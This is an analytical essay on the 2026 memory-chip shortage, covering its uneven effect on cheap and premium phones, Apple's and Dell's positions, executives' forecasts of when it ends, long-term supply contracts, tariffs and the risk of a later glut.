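Apple's iPhone revenue rose by 17.5% in the same quarter. If shipments were flat, revenue per phone rose by about as much, through higher prices, more expensive models or both. That is close to the 20% rise in retail phone prices worldwide that Counterpoint estimates for 2026 so far. Dell raised its PC prices by 15–20% at the end of 2025, according to IT之家's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026). Apple's laptop price rises in June were therefore normal in size for the industry, but they came about half a year after Dell's.

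### Why expensive phones suffer less

A gigabyte of memory costs much the same whether it goes into a cheap phone or an expensive one. If memory became four and a half times as expensive, a $150 phone with $20 of memory would cost $70 more to make, which is nearly half its price, while a $1,000 phone with $50 of memory would cost $175 more, or 17.5% of its price. To cover the increase, the maker of the cheap phone would have to charge $220, and many of its customers bought it because they could not afford more than $150.

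Smartphone shipments to Africa fell by 39% in the third quarter, the largest drop of any region, and Omdia found that some people in poorer countries were going back to basic phones without apps. Shipments to North America held up fairly well because people there buy more expensive phones and can pay through their network operator or trade in an old phone. In May, Counterpoint Research's *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026) warned that phones under $150 could in effect disappear for good in some places. Supplies of the older low-power memory used in cheap phones were on course to fall by more than 40% in 2026.

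Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo sell many cheap phones and had to choose between losing money on them and selling fewer. All three raised prices, and Xiaomi also cut back in some foreign markets. Apple doesn't sell cheap phones, so it never faced that choice.

### Outbidding phone makers but not data centres

As early as February, MacTech's *Apple likely to weather the ongoing memory shortage* (2026) cited a Counterpoint forecast to argue that Apple would come through better than its rivals. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026) predicted that premium phones would hold up and that smaller makers would merge or leave the market. The prediction about premium phones has been right. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo expects makers with "scale, secure supply and a premium mix" to keep gaining share, which describes both Apple and Samsung. Samsung also has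 the advantage of making its own memory. Apple finished its financial year with record revenue of $479 billion, up 15%, as Parekh notes.

But Apple's advantages mostly help it compete for memory with other phone makers, not with data centres. Zuhair reports in *Dell CEO Says AI Memory Demand Will Explode to Unimaginable Levels* that memory makers have been signing agreements of up to five years with the big cloud companies, and takes these as a sign that the companies will spend almost anything to secure supply. Apple expected to be short of iPads and Macs for the whole holiday quarter, which suggests that its buying power is no longer enough, although trouble getting processors also contributed.

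Apple could pay far more for memory than it does, but it has no reason to pay so much that it loses money on an iPad. A cloud company can pay more for the same capacity if it expects the server to earn more. Apple's bid therefore depends on what each product can earn rather than on how much cash the company has. Cash is more useful for paying in advance or committing to several years of purchases, which smaller phone makers can't easily do.

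Apple can get memory ahead of Xiaomi and still not get enough. The shortage is a serious problem for the iPad and for Apple's profit margins, but it doesn't threaten the company. It even benefits Apple while rivals are retreating, because someone who switches to an iPhone in 2026 may stay for years and buy Apple's services.

### Michael Dell's warning

Four days after TIME published the Ternus interview, TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* reported that Michael Dell, the chief executive of Dell Technologies, had warned that the memory crisis was likely to last until 2030. According to IT之家, he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected supply to get worse in 2027 because AI data centres were still absorbing DRAM and HBM. His company had about $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders, and he said memory was holding them up. Since a new memory factory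 takes about four years to build, he did not expect much new capacity before 2029 or 2030.

He had already told a Goldman Sachs investor conference on 9 September that there was a "structural shortage probably worse in 2027 than in 2026" (Burke, 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*), so he was not reacting to any event in October. The $95 billion figure is also older, dating from the end of Dell's second financial quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines*).

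Dell Technologies knows the memory market well because it buys so much memory, but it also benefits when customers fear a shortage. A forecast of worse shortages gives them a reason to plan their orders with Dell earlier, as one of its sales executives urged businesses to do on 20 October. The executive said that late planning could add 60 to 120 days to a project.

Dell's position also differs from Apple's because Dell sells the AI servers that use so much memory. Every server in its $95 billion backlog needs memory from the same few makers that supply Apple. Dell also finds it easier to raise prices. At the September conference, Michael Dell said the company passes on its higher costs in full, and that customers would rather pay more than go without machines, because without them they "can't run their business". Someone with a working iPhone can keep it for another year, and IDC finds that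 many phone owners are doing that.

Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, has gone further than his chief executive, telling Morgan Stanley that shortages of key parts could last more than five years and that memory and hard disks worried him most, according to *戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样* (李佳, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Clarke argued that the eight hardware booms of the past 40 years came from customers replacing old equipment, whereas AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, create new work for computers. He expects the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) to grow 87-fold by 2030.

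Clarke's argument is a good reason to expect demand to keep growing, but we can't use it to work out how much memory the world will need. Better chips and software let the same memory handle more tokens, so an 87-fold rise in tokens would require a much smaller rise in memory. The size of that smaller rise is very hard to predict five years ahead.

### Forecasts of the shortage's end

The shortage could end in stages. First, prices could stop rising while staying several times higher than in 2025. Later, Apple might be able to buy all the memory it wanted at those prices. A return to the old prices would probably come last, if at all, since IDC says phone makers increasingly see the higher costs as permanent. Contract prices are already rising more slowly, so they could stop rising fairly soon, but that isn't evidence that the later stages are close.

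On the 2 November earnings call, Ternus forecast that memory price rises and shortages would continue into 2027, according to a CNET headline reproduced in ClawBeat's *Apple CEO Ternus Says Memory Price Hikes and Shortages Will Continue* (2026). He did not predict when they would stop, so his forecast gives only a minimum duration.

Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said demand would exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028 and that he saw "greater tightness" coming, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). In June the company had said it had no idea when the shortage would end, according to Shilov's *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* (2026). Mehrotra's forecast doesn't contradict that, because he didn't say what would happen after 2028. The chief executive of SK Hynix expects the shortage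 to last until 2030.

*Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, from the consulting firm Deloitte, makes a vaguer prediction of two to four years of upheaval in the market.

| Who | Date | Forecast | Interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Ternus, Apple | 2 November 2026 | Price rises and shortages continue into 2027 | Buys memory, and has to explain higher prices and lower margins | ClawBeat |
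| Michael Dell, Dell | October 2026 | Worse in 2027, with little new capacity before 2029 or 2030 | Buys memory, but sells AI servers | IT之家 |
| Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | Reported 1 October 2026 | Demand exceeds supply in 2027 and 2028 | Sells memory | Slashdot |
| Chief executive of SK Hynix | Reported 21 October 2026 | Shortage lasts until 2030 | Sells memory | IT之家 |
| IDC | 14 October 2026 | Phone market recovers in 2028 at the earliest | Sells research | IDC |
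| Omdia | Reported 2 November 2026 | Memory costs stay high and phone shipments fall again in 2027 | Sells research | Semiconductor Today |
| Counterpoint | Mid-2026 | Shortage persists in 2027 | Sells research | Newsquawk |

Everyone in the table expects 2027 to be difficult. The latest dates for the shortage's end come from people who gain if customers believe them. A phone maker that expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign a long contract at a high price in 2026 than one that expects prices to fall in a year. The research firms have less to gain, and none of their forecasts reaches 2030. But they mostly forecast phone sales, which could recover before memory becomes plentiful if people have to replace their old phones.

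Past forecasts have tended to be too optimistic. In March, Omdia expected phone shipments to fall by 7% in 2026, compared with 12% in its November forecast, and TrendForce repeatedly raised its forecasts of memory prices. This is some reason to take the gloomier forecasts seriously, but forecasters who underestimate a growing boom often fail to predict its end as well.

The shortage will very likely last through 2027 because few new factories can open before then. If AI spending keeps growing, it will more likely than not last through 2028. Any forecast for 2030 is mostly a guess about AI spending, and the chief executive of a memory company can't make that guess much better than anyone else.

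### New factories and long-term contracts

Published dates for new supply range from late 2027 to 2030. Zuhair expects new capacity in the second half of 2027, while Michael Dell expects little before 2029. They may have different factories in mind. Memory prices began to rise sharply in autumn 2025, and a factory takes an estimated two to four years to build. One started that autumn would open between autumn 2027 and autumn 2029, and one started a year later would open between 2028 and 2030. New factories also take time to reach full output, so relief will probably come gradually over several years.

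Long-term supply agreements, which reserve set volumes for a customer, may keep much of that relief from reaching Apple. By June 2026 Micron alone had signed agreements worth $100 billion, and by October it had sold most of its capacity for 2027.

Customers without long-term agreements can face a worse shortage even while the world's supply of memory is growing. Suppose a memory maker produces 100 units a year, of which 50 go to customers with agreements (these numbers are invented). The next year it produces 110, but its agreements cover 65. Output has grown by 10%, but the amount left for everyone else has fallen from 50 to 45.

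In the longer term, the same contracts could help end the shortage, because a customer's promise to buy for five years removes some of the risk that makes memory makers reluctant to build factories. Deloitte advises companies to sign such contracts to secure supply and price, and to look for other suppliers too. The $33 billion rise in Apple's purchase commitments may include some such contracts. If so, Apple is better protected than its comments about the shortage suggest.

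CXMT could double its output by 2028, according to forecasts that TechRadar cites, but most of the additional memory will probably stay in China.

### Tariffs and government intervention

A US tariff on imported memory would hurt Apple in the short term, because it would raise costs without producing more chips. Apple has most of its products assembled abroad, so a tariff on loose chips would barely affect it, but one that also covered the memory inside finished devices could be expensive. At a hypothetical rate of 25%, the roughly $105 of memory estimated earlier for an average iPhone would cost about $26 more. Companies would also rush to import memory before the tariff took effect, temporarily worsening the shortage. A tariff might encourage factories in the United States, but they would take as long to build as any others.

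Companies that buy memory would gain if the government made chipmakers reserve some output for them, but this would go against the chipmakers' interests. In July, a trade group whose members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lobbied against government intervention in the domestic memory supply, arguing that this would make the shortage worse. It proposed tax deductions on consumer electronics instead (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*).

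The chipmakers are right that a government can't create memory by ordering who should receive it. If phone makers got more chips, data centres would get fewer. But this would be worse overall only if data centres needed the chips more, and a phone maker would reasonably disagree. The chipmakers' better argument is that price controls could lead them to build less, because they lose money when prices collapse and rely on good years to pay for new factories. They don't seem close to that point in 2026, though. Micron's latest gross margin was above 86%, so even a large price cut would leave it very profitable.

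Their alternative, a tax deduction for people who buy phones or laptops, would mostly benefit them. It would make devices cheaper for buyers, so more people would want one. But if the supply of memory is fixed, device makers can't build many more, so they would use the extra money to bid against each other for the same chips. Much of the tax break would then go to the memory makers through higher prices. The deduction would make more sense after new factories open, but by then it would no longer be needed.

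Government intervention would not necessarily help Apple either, because a government that rationed memory might well put weapons, hospitals and carmakers ahead of tablets.

### A fall in AI spending, and the risk of a glut

Of the changes on this list, only a fall in AI spending could end the shortage quickly. Memory makers could switch much of their data-centre production to memory for phones and laptops without waiting years for new factories. Each wafer they moved from HBM back to ordinary DRAM would also yield roughly three times as many gigabytes.

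Some current orders for memory may exceed what buyers need. In a shortage, customers often order the same parts from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders later, or stockpile in case things get worse. Michael Dell said in September that his company watches for double ordering by its customers and had seen none, but phone makers may be behaving differently. IDC reports that some have raised production plans despite weak sales because they expect parts to be even scarcer in 2027. If people don't buy those phones, their makers will cut their memory orders.

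Howell at the Center for Strategic and International Studies has warned about overcapacity. Memory makers are deciding in 2026 how much to build for 2028 and beyond, while nearly everything they make sells at a very high price. If AI spending slowed just as the new factories opened, there would be too much memory. Long-term agreements would protect memory makers for a while by obliging customers to keep buying, but a customer with far more memory than it needed would press hard to renegotiate.

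A glut would help Apple, though not immediately. The company would still have a stock of expensive memory and commitments to buy more, so its costs would fall later than the market price.
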